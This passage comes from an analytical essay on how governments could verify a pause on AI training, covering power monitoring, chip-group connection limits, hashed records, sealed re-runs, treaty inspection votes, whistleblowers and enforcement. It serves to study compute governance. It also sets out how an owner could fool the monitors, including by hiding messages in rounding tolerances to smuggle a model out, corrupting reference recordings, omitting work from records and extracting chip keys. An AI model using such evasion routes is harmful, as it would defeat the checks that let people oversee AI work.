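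In the test, this trick hid up to 41% of the chip's capacity. In the calculated worst case, the hidden work could reach 116%, exceeding 100% because it could use a faster number format than the declared work. The hidden operations in the test needed unusually few resources, so real training would be harder to conceal. The upper limit would drop to 5.9% if inspectors could also re-run the declared work and knew the chip's clock speed, and if several other favorable assumptions held. No method is yet ready to confirm the clock speed at someone else's site. If a whole site behaved like one chip, 5.9% of its yearly capacity would equal about three weeks of full use, enough for nine forbidden runs at the intelligence center.

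In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), the same three researchers also looked for the repeating pattern of training in a whole building's electricity use. They could detect training hidden among other work, but only in simulated data.

A live power reading would itself leak secrets. If the center's power use jumped at three in the morning, a rival might conclude that an attack was coming. An information barrier could keep the readings inside the building and release only a monthly yes or no on whether the center had complied, but a forbidden run could then end weeks before anyone outside learned of it.

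### Limits on connections between chips

Chips that train one model together must keep exchanging their changes to it, while chips that run a finished model send out little except their answers. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. The 5,000 chips would make about 39 groups.

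The changes to a model with 100 billion parameters fill about 200 gigabytes. Exchanging them once over a connection of 100 megabits per second would take at least 4.4 hours, so the 10,000 exchanges of a plausible training run would take five years. The group's written answers would need less than a tenth of that connection's capacity.

Inspectors would only have to examine cables and switches, so they would learn the layout of the building but nothing about the work done there. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology. A limit on connection speed would be harder to apply to an intelligence center, which needs fast connections for satellite pictures and recorded calls. But the limit could apply only to outgoing traffic, because groups that cannot send their changes quickly cannot train together, however fast they can receive.

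Each group could still train a model by itself. A group of 128 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 90 days, and groups would have to be cut to about 31 chips for that to take a year. A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would be much easier to enforce, because 128 chips would need 25 years to reach it.

Developers are also learning to train with fewer exchanges. If the groups shared their changes only once every hundred steps, the five years in the example would drop to less than three weeks. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) lists this among the open questions about the method, along with the right group size.

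A state that owns the building could also add a cable, so someone would have to watch the connections and check what people carried in. Governments have accepted a permanent foreign presence before, though outside the gate. American monitors stayed at Votkinsk for thirteen years, and Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah in return, according to Uppsala University (2026).

### Sealed records and random re-runs

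To rule out training inside a group, inspectors need evidence of what its chips computed. The owner can keep the records and hand over only a *hash* of each one, a short string of digits calculated from the record. Inspectors cannot work back from the hash to the record, but if the owner later changes a single letter, the record's new hash will not match the one they hold.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a gateway that would hash all traffic into and out of a data center. A glass splitter on the outgoing fiber would give the owner a copy of everything the inspectors received, so the owner could confirm that the copy contained only hashes. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers, but they have not built one.

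Their gateway is designed to stop the results of secret work from leaving the building, and it does not directly prevent the work. A company would gain little from a secret model that it could not take out, but an intelligence service could use one on the spot. The model's answers would still pass through the gateway, and inspectors could discover that the declared model had not produced them. To do so they would re-run a sample of the work, which in Cankaya's plan takes four steps:

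1. Inspectors choose some of the hashes at random.
2. The owner brings the matching records into a sealed room inside its own building.
3. Computers from each government, and from a third party, check the records against the hashes and repeat the calculations.
4. If all the computers agree, the room releases only the result.

Random checks are efficient. Suppose the owner trained a forbidden model and recorded the work as translation. About 0.63% of the site's records would then be false, and the chance that n random checks would hit at least one of them is

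1 − (1 − 0.0063)^n

With 475 checks, the chance is 95%. A data center ten times as large would need no more checks if it had the same share of false records.

Computers do not always repeat a calculation exactly, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change how chips round them. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which describes a similar check for the customers of AI companies, allows for small differences. Cankaya and colleagues warn that an owner could hide messages in that tolerance, at roughly 0.1 bits for each token (a word or part of a word) that a model writes. If the 5,000 chips each wrote 2,000 tokens a second, the owner could smuggle a one-terabyte model through the gateway in about three months. Cankaya and colleagues would prevent this by having the owner log a few technical settings, so that the re-run gives identical results.

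Re-running cannot expose work that the owner left out of the records. To address this, Scher and Thiergart rely on *compute accounting*, in which the owner shows that the declared work used so much of the chips' time that too little remained for a violation. At the intelligence center, unexplained time would have to stay below about 280,000 of the 44 million chip-hours available each year.

Idle chips complicate the calculation, because armed forces keep spare capacity for emergencies. Cankaya suggests filling the chips' memory with random numbers, which leaves no room for a training run, and then demanding pieces of that data back within a very short time. Filling the working memory of a group of chips would take tens of minutes, and engineers have only begun to experiment with the method.

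The sealed room is also the most dangerous place for the owner's secrets, since a rival's computers would be processing raw intelligence there. One leaked bit could tell the rival whether a certain officer's name appears in the intercepted calls. A malicious computer could send that bit by returning a different result from the others, so Cankaya would cap the number of mismatches allowed before an investigation starts. He also wants to keep the room as small as three server racks so that it is practical to guard. His design is a working draft, and he asks readers to find its faults.

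Cryptography might eventually make the room unnecessary. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that someone performed a calculation correctly without revealing the data. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion parameters over 2,048 words or parts of words. At that speed, 475 proofs would take less than five days, so computing time is no longer the main obstacle for models of that size. But most of these systems reveal the model's architecture, and nobody has yet combined them with an exact account of a chip's rounding errors.

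### Chips that report on their own use

A chip can contain a secret number, called a private key, and use it to sign a report on the software the chip has run. Inspectors could check the signature from abroad. Baker and colleagues consider such built-in features the most informative technical method but see severe security problems with them. An owner who extracts the key can sign false reports. Scher says current chips are not secure enough against a state that has them in its own building.

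The owner also has reasons for distrust. If an American company designed the chips in a Chinese intelligence center, Beijing would suspect a backdoor, and it might be impossible to rule one out. Cankaya describes an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon. They added no parts, and the change was almost undetectable with an electron microscope.

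Another idea is to attach a secure processor to each chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version, called FlexHEG, in less than two years. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still places the wider FlexHEG framework at an early design stage. A general might also object to equipment that could disable an intelligence center if a sensor failed.

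| Method | What it would show at the site | What it could reveal | Stage in late 2026 | How the owner could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power readings | Whether the chips' activity matches the declared work | When analysts are busy | Tests on single chips; simulations of whole sites | Corrupt the reference recording |
| Slow connections between groups | That the groups are not training one model together | Number and layout of chips | Proposal using mostly existing parts | Add cables, or train inside one group |
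| Hashed records | That nobody changed the records later | Volume and timing of work | Gateway designed but not built | Leave work out of the records |
| Random re-runs | That the recorded work really took place | Possibly a few bits of raw intelligence | Working draft | Leave work out of the records |
| Reports signed by chips | Which software each chip ran | Whatever a hidden flaw in the chip exposes | Features exist but are too weak against a state | Extract the key |

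All five methods would also work less well if the difference between training and running a model mattered less. Ansari warns that the distinction may stop being reliable as developers get more out of the computing power they use to run models. The intelligence center could follow every rule on training and still use its 5,000 chips to write millions of worked examples, which a laboratory elsewhere could use to train a better model.

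### Moving AI chips away from military bases

A simpler arrangement would be to ban large groups of AI chips from sensitive military sites. The intelligence service would move its 5,000 chips to a separate building that held nothing else of military value, and its analysts would use them over encrypted lines. Inspectors in that building could not accidentally see a missile or a war plan. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this raises t_secure, the amount of openness the owner can safely allow.

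Inspections of the bases would become easier too, because inspectors would look for objects rather than interpret calculations. Managed access works well for that, since the host could cover everything in a bunker that was plainly too small to be a server rack. If the host had hidden the 5,000 chips there, it would have to remove more than 600 servers, each weighing about 130 kilograms, before the inspectors came in. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host has 12 hours from the inspectors' arrival in the country to start recording the vehicles that leave a site.

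This would make the armed forces more vulnerable. An enemy could cut the lines between the analysts and their chips, and it would know exactly which building to bomb. Some supporters of a treaty count the known location as an advantage. The commentary in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article V Chip Consolidation* notes that gathering chips in a few places would make them easier to destroy if a country kept violating the treaty.

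Ships and aircraft need some chips on board because they cannot count on a connection in wartime. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents outside declared facilities. A navy that put 16 on each of 300 ships would have 4,800 chips, nearly as many as the intelligence center. The ships could not train a large model together over satellite links, but the navy could bring them ashore. Stricter rules for equipment on ships and aircraft would be hard to negotiate. *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts severe political obstacles to detailed regulation of mobile AI devices in areas such as weapons.

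The change might be smaller than it sounds for the Pentagon, which already gets much of its AI from company data centers. Its dispute with Anthropic gave it a reason to want computing power that no supplier can withhold. A ban on chips at bases would still allow that, because the government could own a separate building and employ everyone in it. But it could no longer keep foreign inspectors out.

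### Whether lighter access can give equal assurance

The MIRI draft would let some sensitive sites have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. To give equal assurance, that monitoring could leave no more computing unexplained than inspectors would tolerate at a company's data center. For these 5,000 chips, the limit is about 0.6% of a year's computing. Even on the most favorable assumptions, power meters would leave nine times that much unexplained. Re-running the site's computations could in theory meet the limit, but only with a rival's computers inside the building, which an intelligence service may find worse than a rival's inspectors. With the technology of late 2026, a site monitored only by power meters would in practice be exempt from a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP.

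A better compromise would be to let inspectors in but keep them away from the data. They could count the chips, check that they were in groups of no more than 31 with slow outgoing connections, and return unannounced to look for new cables. With the screens covered, they would learn nothing about targets. A group of 31 H100s has about 2.5 terabytes of memory, enough to run a model with a trillion parameters, so the translation and the search for launchers could continue. The service could no longer train large models, but the pause forbids that anyway.

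This would work best in the first year or two. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a group would have to shrink to about ten chips after one year to keep its abilities constant, and ten chips would be too few to hold that model. By then inspectors would need the sealed rooms or something as good. *Verification for International AI Governance* estimated in 2025 that, with a serious effort, governments could within a few years verify AI work in data centers by using special monitoring hardware and a data center that both sides had checked. If a pause began before that equipment was ready, a military that refused to admit inspectors would have to switch its chips off or ask the other parties to take its word.

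## Who can order an inspection of a great power

Power meters and sealed rooms help only at sites that a government has declared. If the United States suspected that China had an undeclared cluster under an air base, someone would have to decide whether inspectors could go there. Past arms control agreements settled such questions through votes, requests for consent and yearly quotas. These agreements differ most in how much support an accused state needs to keep inspectors out.

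### Voting to stop a chemical weapons inspection

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*, any member may request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council of 41 member states votes within 12 hours to stop it, which it may do only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Stopping an inspection takes three quarters of all council members, or 31 votes, so an abstention helps the inspection. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

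If the United States accused China while both had seats on the council, the other 39 members could vote. Blocking the inspection would take 31 votes, so it would go ahead if nine members refused to block it. The group of Western countries has ten seats, so America's nine partners in the group could save the inspection by themselves. Even the council's large majority against Syria over its chemical weapons in 2020 would have been too small to block an inspection. That vote was 29 to 3, with 9 abstentions, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

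No country requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention from 1997 to July 2025, according to *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), a report by the OPCW, which carries out the convention's inspections. The OPCW also warned that missing paperwork could delay such an inspection. For example, 51 of its 193 members had not said where inspectors should enter their country.

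Governments have had occasions to request a challenge inspection. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three Syrian sites they linked to chemical weapons. In *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Greengarden (2020) argues that the three governments should have asked for an inspection instead. OPCW inspectors had already visited one of the sites, the Barzah research center, twice under a separate arrangement and found nothing suspicious. But Syria had postponed the first visit, which gave it more than five weeks to clean up, and the inspectors did not see every area.

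A challenge inspection might have produced a third clean report, which Syria would have cited as proof of innocence. An accuser also has to explain its suspicions, which can expose its spies. FDD (2021), a hawkish Washington think tank, points out that only member states can request access to a suspect site, so the inspectorate cannot take this risk on a government's behalf. The voting rule makes a request very hard to block, but no one has tested whether a great power would admit the inspectors, and American law lets the president refuse them.

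If the nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 ever takes effect, a country that accuses another of testing will need the votes of at least 30 of the 51 council members to get an inspection.

### North Korea's refusal in 1993

The IAEA can ask for a *special inspection* if a country's declarations and the routine inspections leave too much unexplained. Inspectors need the country's agreement to go beyond the places they normally visit. If the country refuses, the agency's Board of Governors can demand access but cannot force entry.

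In 1992 North Korea told inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. The inspectors' samples suggested it had done so several times. American satellite pictures showed two places that looked like nuclear waste stores, which might have revealed how much plutonium the country had made. When the agency asked to visit them in February 1993, North Korea said they were military sites and refused. In March it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

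The board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council, which in May only urged it to reconsider its withdrawal. China, which could have vetoed anything stronger, abstained. North Korea suspended the withdrawal after talks with the United States, and a 1994 deal put off the disputed inspection for years, and it never took place. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

The request was still useful, because other governments could infer from the refusal that something was probably wrong. But they could not get inspectors into two buildings in a poor and isolated country. The United States or China would be under much less pressure to admit inspectors, and each could veto any Security Council resolution against itself.

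### New START's yearly quota

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, required no vote to order an inspection. Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places with only non-deployed ones. The inspecting side chose the site and gave little more than a day's notice before its team arrived. The two countries completed 328 inspections before the pandemic interrupted them in 2020.

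An inspection quota suits two rivals of similar strength, because each knows that if it obstructs a visit, the other can do the same. Neither has to accuse the other to request a visit, so finding nothing causes no embarrassment. But the quota covered only sites on an agreed list, so an American team could not have used it to visit a secret missile factory. Russia could also end all the visits at once, as it did in 2022.

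### The veto in the MIRI draft

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives two countries much more protection from inspection than the chemical weapons ban gives anyone. Its Executive Council begins with only the United States and China, and a challenge inspection needs the consent of both, even when one of them is the accused state. If the United States asked to inspect the air base, China could lawfully refuse. It could also block an inspection in a friendly country. The council may admit other powers later, but each would also have a veto.

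The council considers the evidence before it decides, so Washington would have to show Beijing why it suspected the base. If a Chinese engineer supplied the evidence, Beijing might work out who it was.

A veto would also prove little. Suppose other governments think there is a 10% chance that the base hides a forbidden cluster. They expect a guilty state to veto 90% of requests, and an innocent one to veto half of them to protect its military secrets. After a veto, the chance of guilt is

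(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 17%

If refusing an inspection were a breach of the treaty, innocent states would refuse less often. If they refused only one request in ten, a refusal would raise the chance that a state was guilty to 50%.

If both members do consent, the draft requires the host to open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials from other parties may search people and vehicles that leave. The host could wipe its records in that time, but it would struggle to remove thousands of chips. It must also approve the individual inspectors, which gives it another chance to stall unless both sides have agreed on a list beforehand.

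Scher and colleagues rely more on the two powers watching each other than on the council. Besides the resident inspectors who approve training runs, auditors from both countries would work inside selected high-risk organizations, such as former AI laboratories, and each country could interview the other's researchers. Each would also gather its own intelligence, and all parties would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites or hide from them.

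These measures need no vote and would make cheating at a declared site difficult. A resident inspector can notice that 500 chips have disappeared, and a satellite can photograph the trucks carrying them away. But neither can confirm what is under an air base. Interviews may not help much either, because a researcher's government may send someone to sit in.

Negotiators could fix much of this by borrowing from New START. The United States and China could each have the right to a fixed number of inspections a year at undeclared sites, with no vote required and with managed access to protect secrets. Either could still turn inspectors away, but doing so would break the treaty.

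### How the website version differs

The earlier version has no such veto. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets up a 15-member council of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members that the parties elect for two-year terms. A majority can approve a challenge inspection. The accused state may vote if it has a seat, but it could block the inspection only if seven other members opposed it or abstained. It can still object to individual inspectors.

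| Agreement | How an inspection goes ahead | What the accused needs to block it |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Automatically, unless 31 of 41 council members object | 31 other members |
| Nuclear test ban of 1996 (not in effect) | 30 of 51 council members approve | 22 members that do not approve, which may include itself |
| IAEA special inspection | The agency asks and the state agrees | Its own refusal, though the board can then demand access |
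| New START (expired) | The other side uses its quota, at listed sites only | No lawful way, short of suspending or leaving the treaty |
| Website version of the AI treaty | 8 of 15 council members approve | 8 members that do not approve, which may include itself |
| Later version by Scher and colleagues | The United States and China both approve | Its own veto, if it is one of those two |

The two versions also differ on secrecy. The website version's agency would keep declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation, while the later version's technical body would pass everything to the US and Chinese governments. If France declared a training run for a submarine model under the later version, both governments would learn the details, but France would have no equal right to information about their runs.

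The later version's clear advantage for Washington and Beijing is that neither would have to trust an international agency's word about the other, and Scher and colleagues doubt that either would. An agency might also fail to keep secrets, as when American spies used the UN inspections in Iraq. But France and other nuclear-armed countries would have good reason to reject the later version. A compromise might let the two largest powers see each other's declarations while an agency kept everyone else's confidential.

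In the later version, the council members also fund the technical body, so either could cripple it without casting a vote by withholding its share. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) reports that the United States has stopped funding work to find and destroy chemical weapons. The website version spreads the cost among all parties, although the richest would still pay the most.

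### What 20 inspections a year can find

Both versions allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. The cap protects the host from harassment, but it makes a random search nearly useless.

Suppose that 200 buildings in a country could hide a forbidden cluster and one of them does. If inspectors choose at random, their chance of finding it in a year is

20 ÷ 200 = 10%

If inspectors draw a new sample each year, their chance of finding the site rises to only 41% after five years. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs 117 days for a 10^26 FLOP run. In that time, inspectors would make about six visits and have a 3% chance of finding the site. For a smaller cluster that could fit in any of 2,000 buildings, the yearly chance falls to 1%.

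Splitting the cluster among five of the 200 buildings would not help the cheater, since inspectors would then have a 41% chance of reaching at least one of the five in a year. Raising the cap to 100 inspections a year would give inspectors a 50% chance of finding a cluster kept in one building, but the host would have to accept about two inspections a week.

Good intelligence achieves more with fewer visits. If intelligence agencies draw up a shortlist of N sites, and h is the chance that the real one is on it, then for a list of at least 20 sites the chance of finding it is

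h × 20 ÷ N

If there is an 80% chance that the right site is on a list of 40, inspectors would find it 40% of the time. If the agencies could cut the list to 20 without losing accuracy, inspectors would find it 80% of the time. In the other 20% of cases, the site would not be on the list, so repeated inspections of the listed sites would not find it.

In the later version, the cap of 20 inspections would matter little to the United States or China, because each could veto all of them. It would mainly limit inspections in other countries.

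### Whistleblowers and secrecy law

The best shortlist of sites may come from people who work at them, since insiders helped expose most of the known secret weapons programs. Both versions protect anyone, including officials, contractors and suppliers, who in good faith reports hidden chips, undeclared data centers or forbidden training. Governments may not dismiss, prosecute or imprison these people or punish their families, and contracts that require silence do not apply to such reports. Other parties must offer asylum and travel documents. Mistreating a whistleblower would itself be a violation.

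Scher and colleagues note that the nuclear inspection system has no explicit protection of this kind, but they do find precedents for asylum. A 1949 American law let the CIA bring in up to 100 people a year, along with their families, and another from 1992 offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union.

Secrecy laws could undo much of this protection. In the United States, the Espionage Act makes it a crime to pass defense secrets to people not entitled to receive them. Intelligence staff may take a complaint to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees in Congress, but not to a foreign inspector. In China, passing state secrets to a foreign organization can bring life imprisonment, or death in the most serious cases.

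The draft forbids criminal charges over a protected report, but each country would have to change its own laws to comply. Congress might add exceptions, as it did for chemical inspections. Prosecutors could also charge a whistleblower over some other secret in the same document, such as the layout of a base.

Secrecy laws matter most if only a few people know about a program. Suppose 200 people know of an illegal site and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is

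1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 63%

If fear of prison cuts each person's chance to 0.05%, the total falls to about 10%. If only 30 people know, the total is 14% even without that fear. These figures assume that people decide independently, but they may not if they all trust the same commander.

Asylum helps only people who can leave, and staff with access to secrets often need permission to travel. An American who fled to China with details of a Pentagon site would also look like a traitor to many Americans. Scher and colleagues raise a similar concern about paying whistleblowers, which could look like paying people to defect.

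They still expect whistleblowers to come forward, since governments would probably sign such a treaty only when fear of AI was widespread. Ordinary data center engineers may do so, but it is less likely among people whom an army has picked for a secret project and told that the other side is cheating. A narrow legal exemption might help by letting insiders tell a resident inspector only where undeclared chips are.

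### After a finding of breach

In the later version, the council also decides whether a party has broken the treaty, so the United States and China can each veto a finding of violation as well as an inspection. If both agree that there was a violation, they can order more monitoring, require the violator to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend military action. In the website version, a majority of the 15 members can do the same.

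Syria shows how little a formal finding may achieve. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and OPCW investigators later established that it had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. Members suspended its voting rights only in April 2021, according to FDD (2025). SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, writes that a decade of efforts to bring Syria into compliance failed. After President Assad fell, a new government promised in 2025 to cooperate. Members restored Syria's vote in July 2026, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

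Syria was a weak state, though Russia protected it in the Security Council. A great power would be harder to punish and would have little reason to give up an important military program to avoid losing a vote.

Both versions call their strongest penalties *Protective Actions*. If a state has credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence or intends to do so soon, it may sabotage the work with cyberattacks, seize chips, or bomb data centers. Except in emergencies, it must first try milder measures such as sanctions. It must explain publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it may not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Other parties promise not to retaliate.

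The council reviews a Protective Action only afterward, so no vote is needed beforehand. Under the later version, China could therefore lawfully block a US inspection of the air base but not a US bombing of it. The United States would need credible evidence for the bombing, which an inspection might have supplied. If it bombed the wrong building, it could veto a finding that it had misused the article.

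### Whether the threat is credible against a nuclear power

Scher and colleagues support the idea with American and Israeli action against Iran, including the air strikes of June 2025, and with the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. A closer precedent is from 1969, when Soviet officials sounded out the United States about an attack on China's nuclear sites. China had tested its first bomb five years earlier. The United States opposed the attack, and the Soviet Union did not carry it out.

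Nuclear weapons do not deter every attack. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones destroyed several of Russia's long-range bombers, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons in response. But Ukraine was already fighting for its survival, whereas the United States would be starting a war with China.

Let r be the chance that a strike leads to nuclear war, W the loss from such a war, d the chance that the secret program would end in disaster, D the loss from that disaster, and s the chance that the strike stops it. If nuclear war is the only cost considered, a strike makes sense only when

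r × W < s × d × D

If nuclear war and an AI disaster would be equally bad, the strike has a 50% chance of working, and leaders put the chance of an AI disaster at 10%, they should accept up to a 5% risk of nuclear war. If they put the chance of disaster at 1%, they should accept only 0.5%. The strike is also much less likely to work once training is complete, because the government can copy the model to other sites.

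The threat is therefore credible only if the attacker is very afraid of AI and the accused knows it. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that enough fear could bring rivals together, as it did when Churchill allied with the Soviet Union against Hitler. The comparison helps explain why the United States and China might sign an AI treaty. It is less useful for explaining enforcement, because those allies were fighting an outside enemy, while the hardest case under a treaty is a leading member that cheats. MIRI imagines one of the two governments being fairly confident that superintelligence would be fatal and the other being less sure. The less convinced government would be more tempted to cheat and less willing to risk a war to stop its rival.

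Economic pressure is less dangerous. MIRI argues elsewhere that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services could deter countries outside the agreement. This might work against a country that has to import its chips, but it would work less well against China, which makes some of its own, or the United States, whose companies design most of the world's AI chips.

The simplest response to cheating would be for the other side to resume training too. The draft makes that difficult to do lawfully, because a country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its AI clusters. A government that had caught its rival cheating would probably ignore these conditions. The threat to resume is believable because carrying it out requires no attack, but resuming would restart the race the treaty was meant to stop, possibly with the cheater ahead.

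Scher and colleagues mention one penalty that would avoid both war and a new race. New chips could contain locks that stop them from working unless several countries regularly renew permission. If China were caught cheating, the United States could refuse to renew permission for Chinese chips, including any moved to a secret site after leaving the factory. The locks would not affect older chips, and they would have to withstand a state that could take the new chips apart. Both armed forces would also have to accept that a rival could switch off their newest chips during a war.

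## How a slowdown could leave governments with a monopoly

Governments could gain a monopoly on advanced AI even if they all obeyed the pause. They could keep using models that nobody else is allowed to have, take physical control of the chips, or classify the research that the pause restricts. The United States did the equivalent of all three with nuclear energy in 1946. In 2026, with no pause in force, it took smaller steps in the same direction with AI.

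### How a monopoly could arise without cheating

Suppose a company finishes a powerful model just before a pause begins, and officials decide it is too dangerous to release. A cap on training would not stop an intelligence service that had tested the model from using it. Without a pause, the service's advantage would be short, because a competitor would soon release an equally good model to the public. Some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a report by Reuters. A pause that held in every country would stop the competitors too, so a 90-day lead could last as long as the pause.

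A government could also gain control of the chips. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, declared facilities would hold most of a country's AI computing power, and the government would have a good excuse to guard them. It could then decide which companies, universities or newspapers may run existing models there, even if it trained no models itself.

If the government later broke the agreement, it would have a head start. With the 8-bit arithmetic and 50% efficiency assumed earlier, a million H100-equivalents could finish a 10^27 FLOP run in about 12 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that scrapping the chips and chip factories could make a breakout take a decade or more. They chose to keep both so people could keep using today's AI.

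Limits on research could give governments a monopoly on knowledge. Article VIII of the treaty version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* restricts five kinds of research, including better training methods, training on ordinary consumer hardware, and more efficient AI chips. An international office would label each activity banned or controlled. No government may do banned research or let anyone else do it. Controlled research may continue if the government monitors it and lets the office review it.

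These rules apply equally to armies and universities. But a government that had to keep a dangerous method from spreading would probably classify it, and then only people with security clearances could work on it. Since the government decides who gets a clearance, an army laboratory could lawfully continue controlled research that a university had to give up.

### The American nuclear monopoly

President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946, almost a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. The act created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the wartime bomb project the following January. The commission owned all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country and nearly all the plants that could make them.

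The act also made secret all *Restricted Data*, which covered the design of nuclear weapons, the production of their materials and the use of those materials to generate power, unless the commission released it. Even a discovery about bombs that a physicist made at home, without seeing any government papers, would have been secret. Lawyers call such information *born secret*. Anyone who shared Restricted Data with intent to harm the United States could face the death penalty. The act even stopped the United States from sharing it with Britain and Canada, which had helped to build the bomb.

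Congress loosened these rules slowly. Companies could own reactors under license from 1954, which meant the government had to share some Restricted Data with them, and they could own the fuel from 1964.

Doing the same with AI would be harder. In 1946 the government already owned almost everything, because it had paid for the bomb project, and there was no nuclear industry to take over. AI companies own their models and have hundreds of millions of customers who would notice a takeover. A pause would remove some of these obstacles, since it would gather the chips in known places and give officials a safety reason for secrecy.

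### Bikini and the Baruch Plan

While Congress was debating the act, the United States was offering to give up its monopoly. On June 14, 1946, Bernard Baruch, a financier Truman had chosen as negotiator, presented a plan to a new United Nations commission on atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mines to enrichment plants, and inspect countries for secret sites. No government could veto the punishment of a violator. Once these controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

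Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union five days later and reversed the order. Governments would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, then work out the controls. He also wanted to keep the veto.

Either order left one side exposed. If disarmament came first, the United States would scrap its main military advantage in return for a promise nobody could check. If control came first, the Soviet Union would open its territory to foreigners and stop its bomb project while the United States still had its bombs and could find reasons to delay disarming.

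On July 1 and July 25, the United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific to test their effect on warships. It had invited foreign observers, including Soviet ones. The tests broke no promise, because Baruch's plan required no disarmament until controls were in place. But a writer in Pravda, the Soviet party newspaper, said the tests undermined belief in American talk of disarmament.

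The Bikini tests probably didn't decide the outcome. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb program in August 1945, and there is little sign that he would have stopped it for any plan Washington could accept. On December 30, 1946, the UN commission approved the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The American arsenal grew from about nine bombs in mid-1946 to well over 100 by August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

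Congress wrote the Atomic Energy Act so that any later international agreement would override conflicting parts of the act. The talks that might have replaced the domestic monopoly produced no such agreement, and the monopoly remained in place after they ended.

The same dispute could arise over AI. Washington might promise to put its classified models and chips under control once inspectors could verify that the Chinese military had done the same. Nobody yet has a way to check classified data centers on terms both militaries would accept, so state programs could stay outside the pause for years after companies had stopped.

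Smaller steps would reduce the risk to each side. If both governments sealed a tenth of their military AI chips every three months, and either could stop when the other did, neither could lose more than a tenth of its chips by going first. They would still need a trustworthy count of the chips at the start.

### The June 2026 shutdown

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic decided it could comply only by disabling both models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

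The government has not published its evidence. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) says that security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen uncovered only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the danger, but outsiders cannot judge its claim without the government's evidence.

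The legal basis was also uncertain. The Commerce Department relied on export law, which treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner as exporting it. But when a foreigner types a question to a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23. The department lifted its restrictions a week later, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic said it would start restoring access on July 1, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*.

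The public evidence does not establish that American agencies kept access to the models during those 18 days. If they did, the episode would be a small example of a state monopoly. The order applied to foreigners, so it would not have stopped an American official from using either model. But Anthropic said it was removing access for "all users" and mentioned no exception for the government.

Some companies that had been testing an older version, Mythos Preview, kept their access during the US shutdown, including Cisco, while the EU's cybersecurity agency had been invited but could not get access, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users Despite US Shutdown Order*. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and breaks codes for the United States, was already using Mythos in April, according to two sources in Axios' *NSA using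 Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The NSA may also have kept the older version through the shutdown, but no public source confirms this.

The shutdown is therefore weak evidence that the government wanted these models for itself, but much stronger evidence that a government can easily control a private model. It needed only one letter, and did not own the chips, seize a building or pass a new law.

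### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

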